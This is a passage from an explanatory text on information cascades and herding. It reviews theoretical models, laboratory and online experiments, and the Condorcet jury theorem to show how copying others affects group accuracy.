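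Cascades also end without outside intervention if people know that the right answer can change. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance before each new student arrives that the better app becomes the worse one. Confidence in the herd gradually falls from 69 percent, since copied choices add no fresh evidence. After about 32 students it reaches 60 percent, and the next student with a contrary review follows that review instead of the herd. Agents in the threshold learning model never abandon a herd this way, because they respond to a majority in the same way however old its evidence is.

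### When wrong herds cannot last

In the simple model, no student ever has evidence stronger than one ordinary review. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, allowed the strength of private signals to vary and proved that wrong herds can occur if and only if that strength has a limit.

Suppose a student has occasionally seen the company's own record of lost messages, and that this evidence can be arbitrarily strong. However confident the herd is, someone will eventually have strong enough evidence to leave it. If the herd is wrong, such people keep arriving until the others switch. Copying also remains slightly informative, because each student who stays with the herd shows that she didn't have very strong evidence against it. The population can therefore form a herd without ever being in a cascade.

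This result applies to the long run, and very strong signals may be so rare that a wrong herd lasts a long time. Weaker conditions can also limit wrong herds. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, calculate that if some people occasionally receive signals that justify 95 percent confidence, rational people form wrong herds at most about 5 percent of the time.

Richer choices can have the same effect as richer signals. If each student announced exactly how likely she thought it was that A is better, the next student could work out what her review said, and no cascade would start. But adding only one more option can make learning worse. In an example from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the truth is either 0 or 1, signals are right 70 percent of the time, and a person's loss is the square of the distance between her choice and the truth. If the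 first person can choose only 0 or 1, her choice reveals her signal. If she can also choose one half, she does so whatever her signal is, because her estimate of the truth is either 0.7 or 0.3, and both are closer to one half than to 0 or 1. The next person learns nothing from that choice, so she also chooses one half, as does everyone after her.

The published version of the paper, Smith and Sørensen (2000), also covers people with different preferences. Each type of person may then form its own herd. Beliefs may instead settle at a point where past choices don't show anyone conclusively which state is true, and each type stays divided between the two options forever. This can happen if an option is equally popular in both states but different people choose it in each.

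When the world has more than two possible states, even strong private signals may not reveal the state in which the herd is wrong. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, gives the example of investors who decide in turn whether to buy a share that may be undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued. They want to buy if it is undervalued, because the price should recover, and also if it is overvalued, because they hope to ride a bubble. Buying is a mistake only if the share is fairly valued. Each investor sees the valuation with random error that follows a bell curve. An extremely low reading can make her almost certain that the share is undervalued, and an extremely high one that it is overvalued, but no reading can make her almost certain that it is fairly valued. Investors can therefore herd on buying a fairly valued share.

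Giving the investors a third option, selling a small amount, can fix this if selling is the best choice when the share is overvalued. Buying is then right only if the share is undervalued, and a high enough reading can rule that out. The general condition, which Chen calls escapability, is that for every action, private signals can provide arbitrarily strong evidence that it is not the best one. If escapability fails, wrong herds occur for at least some initial beliefs.

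Those initial beliefs can determine whether a population learns the truth when there are three possible states. Chen constructs a case in which people with the same preferences and the same kind of signals learn the truth from some starting beliefs and form wrong herds from others. With only two states, a population that learns the truth from one starting belief learns it from any other that doesn't rule out either state.

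### Counting copies as evidence

A rational student who sees 100 people in a row choose A knows that 98 of them were copying. Eyster and Rabin consider people who overlook this and assume each earlier choice reflects only the chooser's own signal, so they treat 100 choices as 100 signals.

In the simple model, this mistake changes how confident students are but not what they choose. Naive students also begin to copy at a lead of two, and their herds are right 69 percent of the time. But after ten choices of A in a row, a rational student is 69 percent sure that A is better, while a naive one is 98 percent sure. Naive herds are therefore much less fragile. After 100 choices of A, a rational student with a contrary review stops copying once one published review favors B, while a naive one needs 99 such reviews.

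Naive inference also causes wrong herds where rational people would always learn the truth eventually. In Eyster and Rabin's main example, signals come in every possible strength, and each person's choice reveals exactly how confident she is. The second person's choice already includes what she learned from the first, but the naive third person treats the two choices as separate evidence, so she counts the first signal twice. The fourth person counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. In simulations, about 11 percent of naive populations became fully confident in the wrong answer.

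If two answers are equally likely at the start, the probability that a rational person becomes at least 99 percent sure of the false one is at most 1 in 99, whatever she has observed. Cascades among rational people can therefore explain frequent mistakes or great confidence, but not frequent mistakes made with great confidence. Widespread certainty in something false needs another explanation, and one possibility is that people count copied choices as new evidence.

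Watching others never makes a rational person worse off on average, but it can hurt a naive one. In this example, when the penalty grows with the fourth power of the error, naive people lose about 1/9 on average in the long run, whereas they would lose 1/16 if they ignored all evidence, including their own, and always chose the midpoint. Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that their model is extreme, because it leaves out every other kind of mistake and assumes people never account for others' copying.

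### Misjudging how many people copy

*Informational herding with model misspecification* (Bohren, 2016) allows for milder mistakes and for mistakes in the opposite direction. In Bohren's model, some people, the observers, see all earlier choices, and others see only their own signal. The second group's choices keep adding new information, so the population always has enough evidence to learn the truth in the long run. Whether it does depends on how many other people the observers believe are also observers.

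Suppose that 80 percent of students are observers, who all currently use the same app, and that the other 20 percent follow their own reviews, which are right 60 percent of the time. The observers' app then gets 11.5 choices for each choice of the other app if it is the better one, but only 7.3 if it is the worse one. An observer who interprets these choices correctly can eventually tell which app is better.

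An observer knows that anyone who chooses against the herd must be following their own review, while anyone who chooses with it is probably copying. The more common she thinks copying is, the more supporting choices it takes to outweigh one dissenting choice.

| Share of students believed to be observers (actual share: 80%) | Supporting choices needed to outweigh one dissenting choice | Herd on the better app (11.5 to 1) | Herd on the worse app (7.3 to 1) |
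|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 3 | can last | can last |
| **80%** | 9 | can last | breaks up |
| **90%** | 19 | breaks up | breaks up |

Observers with a correct belief about how many people copy learn the truth. Those who believe that only 50 percent copy overestimate how much new information other people's choices contain. A herd on either answer makes them more and more certain, so they may become permanently convinced of the wrong one. Those who believe that 90 percent copy underestimate that information. They give each dissenter so much weight that no herd can convince them, and their beliefs never settle.

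The belief only has to be approximately right. In this example, observers learn the truth if they believe that between about 76 and 84 percent of students are observers. If the actual share is 50 percent, the range is wider, from about 40 to 60 percent. If fewer than one student in six is an observer, even people who ignore copying altogether can't get stuck on the wrong answer, because there is enough new information to correct them.

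Mistaken beliefs about how much others copy also affect when public information is useful. If people's beliefs about copying are roughly correct, the timing of a public campaign doesn't affect what they eventually learn. If they underestimate copying, Bohren recommends acting early, because false beliefs become harder to correct as the herd grows. Her example is parents who see many others refuse a vaccine and take each refusal as an independent judgment. If people overestimate copying, a single campaign isn't enough, because even a herd that has settled on the correct choice will break up once the campaign ends.

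### How this compares with a fixed threshold

Bohren's three outcomes resemble the threshold learning model's switching, freezing and learning, most clearly if T measures how much disagreement a person will tolerate. Observers who overestimate how much others copy react to a few dissenters, like agents with a low T, and never settle. Those who underestimate it dismiss dissenters, like agents with a high T, and get stuck on one choice.

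If T measured distrust of the crowd, Bohren's observers and agents with a high T would get stuck for opposite reasons. The observers see too much evidence in the majority's choices, while the agents give those choices too little weight. The stuck populations also differ. Observers with an entrenched belief all use the same app, possibly the worse one, whereas a frozen threshold population remains split, with most people on the better app.

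The models also differ in that students choose only once in a cascade model but can keep changing their minds in the threshold model. This difference may matter less than it seems for rational people. Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Social Learning Equilibria*, study large groups without specifying who moves when. They assume only that each person eventually makes the best choice given her own signal and everyone else's choices. Such a group always agrees, and its shared choice is right at least as often as the strongest possible private signal would be. If reviews are right 60 percent of the time, the group is guaranteed only to be right at least 60 percent of the time, but if signals can be arbitrarily strong, the group is always right.

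The threshold model differs from rational learning mainly in memory and inference. An agent in the model remembers only her current choice and compares a share with her threshold, T, regardless of how that share arose. A rational student considers how many of the choices she sees could have added new evidence. If 6,000 of 10,000 people used A because each had followed her own review, she would be practically certain that A was better. If all 10,000 used A after a cascade that began with the first two, she would be only 69 percent sure. An agent using B with a T of 0.7 would stay with B in the first case, because the share using A is below T, but would be willing to switch in the second.

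## How much evidence people demand before they copy: cascade experiments

A rational person in a cascade model ignores her own evidence as soon as earlier choices outweigh it, even slightly. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested whether real people do this, using two urns. Two-thirds of the balls in urn A were of one kind, and two-thirds of those in urn B were of the other kind, so a single ball favored the right urn two times in three. In each round, the experimenters secretly chose an urn. Each participant in turn privately saw one ball from it, heard the earlier guesses and announced her own. She earned money for her guess only if it was right.

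Copying becomes rational once one option leads by two, as in the messaging app example. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds where early guesses made copying rational.

People can therefore copy against their own evidence, but the result doesn't show how much evidence they need. When a participant's own ball disagrees with the earlier guesses, the odds that the majority is right are even if it leads by one guess and 2 to 1 if it leads by two. Someone who needs odds of 1.1 to 1 before copying therefore behaves just like someone who needs 1.9 to 1. Finding the point where people switch requires situations with many different odds.

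### Thirteen experiments together

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 cascade experiments. The experiments included 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Robin Hanson's *The Wisdom Of Others*.

Weizsäcker's method needs no theory of what participants are thinking. If 100 participants in one experiment heard two guesses of A and then saw a ball favoring B, and the urn really was A in 62 of those cases, contradicting the ball would have won 62 percent of the time. Researchers can then count how many of the 100 did contradict it. If participants have correct expectations, which economists call rational expectations, most of them should contradict the ball whenever doing so wins more than half the time.

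The average participant in cascade experiments contradicted her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1. Weizsäcker found that when copying others would have earned participants more, they made the wrong choice more often than the right one. They earned 53 percent of the possible payoffs, barely more than from choosing at random.

Distrust of careless predecessors can't explain this. Participants sometimes guess against their own signals for no good reason, which makes their guesses weaker evidence than the theory assumes. Weizsäcker's estimate already allows for these mistakes, because he counted how often an option was right after the guesses real participants made.

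Hanson suggests that people also avoid copying because it makes them look unsure of their own judgment. This motive probably matters more outside the laboratory, because participants in the experiments never see one another's signals and so can't tell whether someone followed her own.

### How much of the bias was luck?

*Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper by Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), showed that his method exaggerated the bias. Participants know how the experimenters filled the urns, but Weizsäcker's estimate depended on which urns and balls happened to come up. Many situations occurred only a few times, so luck could make copying look better or worse than it was. In four sets of experimental conditions, the estimates implied that people who guessed first, with nobody to copy, should have contradicted their own signals.

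When luck makes copying look profitable where it isn't, participants who sensibly follow their own signals seem to have failed to copy. To see how much this matters, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied Weizsäcker's method to hypothetical players who know how often others make mistakes and who make fewer mistakes themselves when more is at stake. These players should switch to copying when their own signal has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, but the method put the switching point at about 66 percent for careless players and 56 percent for careful ones.

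The three researchers then made a new estimate from 30,683 decisions, most of which Weizsäcker had also used. They used the true contents of the urns and took only the behavior of earlier participants from the data.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of her own signal being wrong at which a typical participant switches** | 68% | 61% |
| **The same chance as odds** | 2.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
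| **How often participants copied when copying paid** | 44% | 60% |

The bias therefore remains, but it is smaller. Participants were much better at following their own signals when that was the right choice, doing so 92 percent of the time.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also report that when copying paid, participants earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have brought them. This sounds far better than Weizsäcker's 53 percent, but the two figures seem to use different yardsticks. Suppose copying wins 60 percent of the time, and a participant copies in 60 percent of such cases. She wins

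0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent

of the time, which is 87 percent of the 60 percent she could have won. If she had tossed a coin, she would still have earned 83 percent of the best result. So participants gained little from copying, but in close cases like this one there was little to gain.

Small samples may not fully explain Weizsäcker's higher figure. In an online appendix (2008), he repeated the analysis using only situations with more than 100 observations, where luck matters less. The straight line he fitted to these data still gave a switching point of about 66 percent.

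The exact threshold affects how herds form. In the urn game, a lead of two gives a person with a contrary ball odds of 2 to 1, which is enough to make them copy under the new estimate but slightly too low under the old one. In the messaging app example, where reviews are right 60 percent of the time, a lead of two gives odds of only 1.5 to 1, which is too low under either estimate. If every student switched exactly at odds of 1.6 to 1, herds in that example would form at a lead of three and be right 77 percent of the time instead of 69 percent.

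The two analyses also disagree about when people learn well from others. In Weizsäcker's data, participants were fairly quick to follow a unanimous run of guesses once it was several guesses long, but they copied much less when earlier guesses were mixed, even if copying paid. One explanation is that unanimous guesses are easier to interpret. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that participants did better after such runs because the evidence was stronger, not because it was clearer. Both analyses found that people did worse when earlier guesses contradicted their own signals, even after allowing for the stakes.

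Practice may reduce the bias. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues cite their own larger experiment, with almost 20,000 decisions in a single setting, where the tendency to favor one's own signal nearly disappeared. People can also favor their own judgment in tasks that don't involve urns. Yonah and Kessler had participants judge moving dots and choose whether to rely on their own observation or the crowd's judgment. Many relied on themselves, even though the crowd was always the better choice.

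### Copying by people who don't know the answer

Everyone in the basic urn game has equally good evidence, but in most groups some people know the answer and others are guessing. *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment* reports a study of such groups, in which Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi gave Japanese students a quiz in 2010 and 2011. Each question, such as whether a mosquito or a honeybee beats its wings faster, had two possible answers. Students answered one after another, first alone and then again after seeing how many earlier students had chosen each answer.

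For each question, the researchers divided the students into independents, who know the answer and ignore the votes, and herders, who don't know it. "Herder" refers to a lack of knowledge, not a low T, and a student can be a herder on one question and an independent on the next. The researchers assumed that herders guess at random when alone, so half of them are right. If a share h of the group are herders, a share 1 − h/2 of the group should answer correctly alone. If 80 percent answer correctly alone, h is 40 percent.

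Seeing others' votes made groups agree more. In the 2011 experiment, two groups of 52 students answered 120 questions each, which gave 240 sequences of votes.

| Share of right answers in the sequence | Sequences when students answered alone | Sequences when students saw all earlier votes |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 35%** | 24 | 62 |
| **35% to 65%** | 125 | 27 |
| **Above 65%** | 91 | 151 |

The single peak in the middle became two peaks, one where most students were right and a second where most were wrong. But copying probably misled students less often than the second peak suggests. 49 of the 76 sequences that ended with a wrong majority came from questions that fewer than 45 percent of students had answered correctly alone. Those questions were probably misleading to begin with, and Mori and colleagues left them out of their main analysis.

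Among the remaining questions, the harder ones produced wrong majorities more often. When 45 to 55 percent of students answered correctly on their own, and hardly anyone seemed to know the answer, 16 of 43 sequences ended with a wrong majority. This fell to 9 of 46 when 55 to 65 percent were right on their own, and to 2 of 45 when 65 to 75 percent were. No sequence ended with a wrong majority when more than 75 percent were right on their own.

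To find out how herders copy, the researchers subtracted the independents. Suppose 40 percent of a group are herders, and 90 percent of the students who see a certain vote count choose the right answer. The independents account for 60 percentage points, so the herders account for the other 30, which means that three-quarters of the herders chose it. Mori and colleagues fitted a curve to the results. If a share x of earlier voters chose an option, a herder chooses it with probability

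c(x) = ½ [1 + 0.761 tanh(3.80 (x − ½))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

| Earlier voters who chose the option | Herders who choose it |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 50% |
| **60%** | 64% |
| **75%** | 78% |
| **90%** | 85% |
| **100%** | 86% |

A student who knows nothing should follow any majority, because the independents make the right answer more popular on average. But over a third of herders went against a 60 percent majority, and about one in seven went against a unanimous one. Like the participants in the urn experiments, they gave other people's choices too little weight, although some may have had a hunch of their own.

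Herders also responded more strongly to the same percentage when it came from more people. A threshold rule based only on the share who disagree cannot explain this.

### Steep and straight copying curves

An agent who had no opinion of her own and always followed the majority would never choose an option with less than half of the votes and would always choose one with more. Her copying curve would be a step at one half. This is what a T of one half means for someone with no current choice to defend. The measured curve is a smoother version of this step, steep in the middle and flatter at the ends.

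A steep curve has some of the same effects as a threshold because it makes majorities grow. If 60 percent of earlier voters chose A and 64 percent of herders then choose it, A's lead grows among herders and attracts more of them. If the curve were a straight line, so that 60 percent support led to 60 percent copying, herders would preserve a lead but wouldn't add to it.

This difference determines whether a few independents can rescue a group from a wrong majority. If a share x of the votes so far are right, the next vote is right with probability

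(1 − h) + h c(x)

The vote share settles where this probability equals x. If c(x) is a straight line, with c(x) = x, that happens only when x is 1. However few independents there are, they eventually bring nearly everyone to the right answer, because herders copy in proportion to the current vote share and so don't change it on average.

If herders respond to the vote share as a step function, none of them chooses the right answer while it has less than half of the votes. Only the independents then vote correctly, so the share of right votes settles at 1 − h, where h is the share of herders. A wrong majority can therefore last whenever h is above one half.

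The measured curve lies between these cases. If h is 95 percent, a group in which about 27 percent of votes are right can stay at that level indefinitely. If h is 90 percent, the independents move any such group back toward the right answer. Mori and colleagues put the border between these two outcomes at h = 93.4 percent, based on calculations for up to a million voters.

This border is uncertain, because groups of about 50 are too small to show whether a wrong majority would last. A later paper, *Collective Adoption of Max-Min Strategy in an Information Cascade Voting Experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2012), fit the data from the 2011 experiment more closely near an even split and estimated the border at 86.5 percent.

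That paper also tested whether people copy differently when following the crowd earns fewer points. In a new experiment, 120 students each answered three times, first alone, then after seeing the vote counts, and finally after seeing a multiplier for each option. A right answer in the third round earned its multiplier in points, which was roughly the total number of votes divided by the votes for that option. If three-quarters of the votes were for A, for example, correctly choosing A earned about 1.33 points and correctly choosing B earned about 4.

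Choosing options in proportion to their popularity is a safe strategy for a herder under these rules. If she picks A with probability 3/4, she expects 3/4 × 1.33 = 1 point if A is right and 1/4 × 4 = 1 point if B is right.

Herders behaved much like this on average. Near an even split, an extra percentage point of support for an option raised their chance of choosing it by about two points when they saw vote counts, but only about one point when they saw multipliers. Their chance of choosing an option rose nearly in a straight line as its share of the votes went from 25 to 75 percent. Above that share, the chance stayed at about 75 percent, perhaps because some students liked the long shot.

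The same students therefore had a steep curve under one set of payoffs and a nearly straight one under another. This is hard to reconcile with T being a fixed trait that doesn't depend on payoffs.

The straighter curve did not help groups of about 60 much. On the hardest questions, 17 of 38 sequences ended with a wrong majority when students saw multipliers, compared with 18 of 38 when they saw vote counts. On easier questions, herders were right less often with multipliers, because too few of them followed a large majority that was correct. A straight curve would help only in much larger groups.

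Mori and colleagues measured only averages, so their results can't show whether each person copies in proportion to popularity or starts copying at a sharp threshold that varies widely from person to person.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People who copy too little might still mistake the choices they do copy for independent evidence, as the naive people in Eyster and Rabin's model do. Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, showed that this mistake does more harm when people can see more of their predecessors.

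The first person's signal can reach the tenth person directly or through the people in between, and a naive person counts it once for every route. If each person sees each predecessor with probability b, the average number of routes from the first person to the nth is

b(1 + b)^(n − 2)

This is about 1.5 routes for the tenth person if b is 1/4 and 66 if b is 3/4. These numbers apply when each choice reveals exactly how confident the chooser is. Choices between only two options reveal less and the repetition is less extreme, but more links still give early mistakes more influence.

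Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested this with 1,040 participants recruited online. In groups of 40, participants took turns guessing whether a hidden direction was left or right, and earned 25 cents for each correct guess. Each participant received a private signal and could guess correctly 69 percent of the time from this signal alone. Participants also saw each earlier guess in their group with probability 1/4 in sparse networks and 3/4 in dense ones. They knew this probability but not who had seen whose guesses.

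The researchers had decided in advance to compare the last eight people in each group. There were 130 groups of each kind.

| Last eight people in each group | Sparse networks | Dense networks |
|---|---|---|
| **Right guesses** | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| **Gain over using only the private signal** | 8.7 points | 4.1 points |
| **Guesses against their own signal** | 138 | 136 |
| **How often those guesses were right** | 82% | 71% |

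People in sparse networks gained twice as much from others as people in denser networks did, although they saw far fewer guesses. They were no more willing to copy, since they guessed against their own signals almost the same number of times, but those guesses were right more often.

Rational participants would not show this pattern. Dasaratha and He calculated that rational people in these positions would be right at least 97 percent of the time in dense networks, so sparse networks could improve their accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. Naive people would be right about 88 percent of the time in sparse networks and 78 percent in dense ones. Real participants were right less often than either model predicts, but they did better in sparse networks than in dense ones, as the naive model predicts.

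The naive model also predicts that dense networks help people early in the sequence, who would otherwise see too few guesses. Participants in positions 10 to 20 were slightly more accurate in dense networks, at 73.2 percent compared with 72.2. Accuracy across all 40 positions did not differ significantly between the networks.

If repeated information causes the problem, seeing more people's guesses should help when those people haven't copied anyone. A follow-up experiment tested this with 624 new participants. The first 32 people in each group saw only their own signals, and later people saw guesses from some of those 32 but not from one another. Accuracy was now higher in the dense condition (72.5 percent) than in the sparse one (68.2 percent). This is good evidence that people in the dense networks of the main experiment did worse because they failed to allow for copying, not because they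 had too many guesses to look at.

### Too much caution and too little

Participants in these experiments also gave other people's guesses too little weight. Across the main experiment, they went against their own signals only 37 percent as often as the naive model predicts. In the follow-up, people in the dense condition saw an average of 24 independent guesses. The people who made these guesses used their own signals correctly only 82 percent of the time, so each guess was right about 62 percent of the time. The majority of 24 such guesses would still be right nearly 90 percent of the time, but participants were right 72.5 percent of the time.

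One person can make both mistakes, because the weight she gives a choice is separate from whether she notices that it was copied. Suppose students are choosing between apps A and B, and each has her own review, which is right 60 percent of the time. Each also counts every earlier choice, copied or not, as half a review. The students follow their own reviews until one app, say A, leads by three. That lead counts as one and a half reviews, so even a student whose own review favors B chooses A, and later choices add no new evidence.

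| Earlier students, all on A | Reviews behind their choices | Reviews she counts | Correct odds for A | Odds she believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 1 | 1.5 to 1 | even |
| **3** | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| **10** | 3 | 5 | 2.25 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| **20** | 3 | 10 | 2.25 to 1 | 38 to 1 |

Someone choosing an app sticks with her own choice when two students disagree with her, although she should switch. When 20 disagree, she is far too confident that they are right.

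The example shows that one person could make both mistakes, but the group results don't prove that the same people make both. Dasaratha and He point out that a mixture of naive people and people who ignore everyone else would also do worse in dense networks.

Some evidence suggests that people differ and that the setting matters. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) tested whether people notice repeated information. As Dasaratha and He summarize the results, when everyone could see all earlier choices, many participants responded as if their predecessors were rational, while some counted repeated information as new. In a more complicated network, where four people acted at a time, the naive model described more of the choices than the rational one. Being rational there sometimes meant counting a predecessor's choice as evidence against the option she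 chose, to cancel out information already received through others, but few participants did this.

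## Copying and the wisdom of crowds

The majority vote of the 101 students nearly always picks the better app, although each of their reviews is right only 60 percent of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the original theorem concerns majority votes between two options, with simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. Each voter is right with the same probability p, above one half, independently of the others. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

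For the 101 students, the calculation adds up the probabilities of every outcome with at least 51 right votes:

P(majority is right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101, which is about 0.979

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. On average 60.6 voters are right, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the majority is wrong only when the number who are right falls about two standard deviations or more below average. With only 11 voters, the majority is right 75 percent of the time.

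The theorem needs independence because errors cancel out only if people make them separately. If 90 of the 101 students adopt the majority view of the other 11, the vote is right 75 percent of the time, just as if the 90 had stayed at home. Weaker dependence also does a lot of damage. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, the result among n voters varies as much as it would among

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

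independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, 101 voters are worth about nine independent ones, and a million voters are worth ten.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) argue that real voters violate independence so often that the theorem in its usual form can't justify the wisdom of crowds. Under assumptions they consider more defensible, they prove that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In their review of this research, Braha and de Aguiar note that large electorates can still find the truth despite dependence if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows, for example because people mainly influence those near them. Negative correlation can even help, since one voter is then more likely to be right when another is wrong.

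### Majorities that interact before voting

Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, calculate how much accuracy a group loses when its members copy one another before a vote. Suppose five leaders never change their minds, and three of them favor app A, the better one. The other voters have no information of their own. They repeatedly pick a leader or another voter at random and copy that person's choice.

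In the long run, each voter is on A 60 percent of the time. If voters consulted only the leaders, their votes would be independent and the jury theorem would apply. Because they also copy one another, their votes are correlated, and the share on A can stay far from 60 percent for a while. In a very large electorate, this share follows a beta distribution with parameters equal to the numbers of leaders on each side, here 3 and 2. The share exceeds one half with probability 11/16, or about 69 percent.

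The majority is therefore only somewhat more likely to be right than a single voter, however many people vote. Braha and de Aguiar prove that in a very large electorate, the majority always does better than a single voter if most leaders are right. Adding leaders makes the majority more accurate, even if the proportion of leaders who are right stays the same. With 30 leaders on A and 20 on B, the majority's chance of being right rises to about 92 percent.

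Their 2026 paper adds voters who sometimes do the opposite of what they see. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for the example with five leaders.

| Chance that the majority is right | 101 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| **Voters consult only the leaders** | 98% | nearly 100% |
| **Voters consult everyone and always copy** | 68% | 69% |
| **Voters consult everyone and do the opposite one time in 20** | 59% | 51% |

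Here, a little contrariness makes the majority's choice almost useless in a large group. Copying alone favors neither app, so even a slight pull from the leaders eventually shows in the average, but contrary responses push the population toward an even split. With 10,001 voters, only one consultation in 2,000 is with a leader, so the contrary responses overwhelm the leaders' influence. Braha and de Aguiar prove that any fixed rate of contrary responses brings the majority's choice closer and closer to a coin toss as the electorate grows.

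This result assumes that the number of leaders stays the same while the electorate grows. If the 10,001 voters had 500 leaders, 300 of them on A, the same formulas would give a majority that is right about 99 percent of the time, even with one contrary response in 20. The majority's accuracy depends on how much outside information reaches voters compared with how much they hear from one another.

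Braha and de Aguiar also simulated 501 voters with about eight links each on four kinds of network, including the rings and hub-dominated networks discussed earlier. On all four, majorities were less accurate than they would have been if voters had listened only to the leaders. *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) reports that network structure can distort what people believe about others even if nobody has a cognitive bias, and that averaging everyone's perceptions doesn't remove the distortion.

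### How often people copy, and how steeply

The voters in these models can learn only from other people. In most real choices, people also learn from their own experience, so they can decide how much to rely on others. Researchers measured how much people do so in an online experiment with 699 participants, who chose repeatedly among three slot machines. In the experiment, 573 participants played in groups of up to 27 and the rest played alone.

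Each machine paid a few cents, with random variation. For the first 40 of 70 rounds, one machine paid more on average than the other two. In round 41, without announcement, one of the poor machines became the best. The researchers varied the difficulty by changing the gap between the machines' average payoffs, which was 1.26 cents in the easy version, 0.74 in the medium one and 0.30 in the hard one. People in groups saw how many other members had chosen each machine in the previous round. Their only reason to match the others was to find a better machine.

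The researchers then fitted a model to each person's choices. It gives the probability of choosing machine m as

P(m) = σ S(m) + (1 − σ) A(m)

A(m) is the probability that she would choose machine m based on her own winnings. She keeps a running estimate of what each machine pays, updates it after each round and tends to choose machines with higher estimates. S(m) is the probability that she would choose machine m if she went only by what others did. The weight σ, between 0 and 1, measures how much she relies on others and can be read as the chance that she copies in a given round.

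The copying part is

S(m) = (F(m) + 0.1)^θ / Σ (F(k) + 0.1)^θ

where F(m) is the number of others who chose machine m in the previous round and the sum runs over all three machines. The small constant, 0.1, gives a machine that nobody chose some chance of being picked. The conformity exponent, θ, describes how disproportionately she copies the more popular options. It is about which machine she picks when she copies, whereas σ is about how often she copies at all.

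A case with two options and no small constant shows the effect of θ most simply. If 60 percent of people use app A, the odds of copying them rather than the others are 1.5 to 1 when θ is 1, and 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, when θ is 3.

| Share of others on A | θ = 1 | θ = 3 | θ = 10 | θ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **51%** | 51% | 53% | 60% | 98% |
| **60%** | 60% | 77% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| **75%** | 75% | 96% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

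An exponent θ of 1 gives the straight copying curve described earlier, and higher exponents give steeper curves. As θ grows, the curve approaches a step at one half, where copiers all choose the majority option, however small the majority. With three options, copiers in this limit would choose the most popular one, even if fewer than half of the others chose it.

Changing the exponent θ makes the step steeper or flatter but leaves it at one half. Changing T moves the step, so no value of θ corresponds to a T of 0.2 or 0.8.

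### When copying becomes herding

A high exponent produces a herd only if people copy often enough. Near an even split, one extra percentage point of support for an option raises the chance of copying it by θ points. Since people copy with a weight of σ, their overall chance of choosing it rises by σθ points. If σθ is above 1, a small lead grows even when nobody has evidence for the option, but if σθ is below 1, the lead fades unless people's own experience supports the option.

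The researchers' simulations fit this rule. They ran 10,000 simulated groups for each combination of weight, exponent and group size. With a weight of 0.9 and an exponent of 3, a product of 2.7, large groups settled on a good or a poor machine almost at random and then stayed there. Groups did not herd this strongly with a weight of 0.9 and an exponent of 1, or with a weight of 0.3 and an exponent of 3, both of which give a product of 0.9.

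Small groups were less likely to get stuck. In a group of three, a majority can disappear if two people happen to try something else in the same round, while in a group of ten about six people would have to.

### What the participants did

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average conformity exponent** | 1.65 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| **Chance of copying a 60% majority at that exponent (two options)** | 66% | 77% | 75% |
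| **Participants who favored popular machines** | 79% | 82% | 65% |
| **Participants who copied roughly at random** | 18% | 15% | 27% |
| **Participants who avoided popular machines** | 3% | 3% | 8% |

People conformed more steeply on the harder tasks. The average exponents are imprecise (likely range 0.83 to 2.82 for the easy task and 1.57 to 4.85 for the medium one), but a separate analysis of individuals also found that the exponent rose with difficulty. Fewer people favored popular machines on the hard task, though those who did conformed strongly. The others chose at random or avoided the crowd. Some people in the "random" row may have been weak conformists, because the method couldn't reliably detect exponents between 0 and 1.

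People in larger groups gave more weight to others' choices, but their exponent was not higher, meaning they didn't favor the popular machines more steeply when they copied. The average weight was only about 0.3, and it usually fell as the game went on. On the medium and hard tasks, though, some people explored by themselves at first and then increasingly followed the others. These people tended to be the strongest conformists.

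Whether groups did better than individuals depended on the difficulty and on whether the best machine had just changed.

- On the easy task, large groups adapted to the change better than small groups and people playing alone.
- On the medium task, groups did better than individuals for most of the first 40 rounds. Just after the change they did worse, and larger groups were more likely to stay on the machine that had been best before.
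- On the hard task, group size made little difference. Larger groups did very slightly better before the change and slightly worse after it.

In simulations that used the participants' fitted weights and exponents, large groups did better than small ones after the change in about 60 percent of runs on the easy task. On the medium task, small groups did better in about 70 percent of runs. So the tendency to follow popular machines helped large groups find a good one but also made it harder for them to leave it.

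The researchers conclude that herding is most likely in large groups that face difficult tasks. Their evidence supports this more for the medium task than for the hard one, where conformity was also strong but large groups did about as well as small ones. This is probably because many people on the hard task chose at random or avoided the crowd, which kept groups from getting stuck but also made them less accurate.

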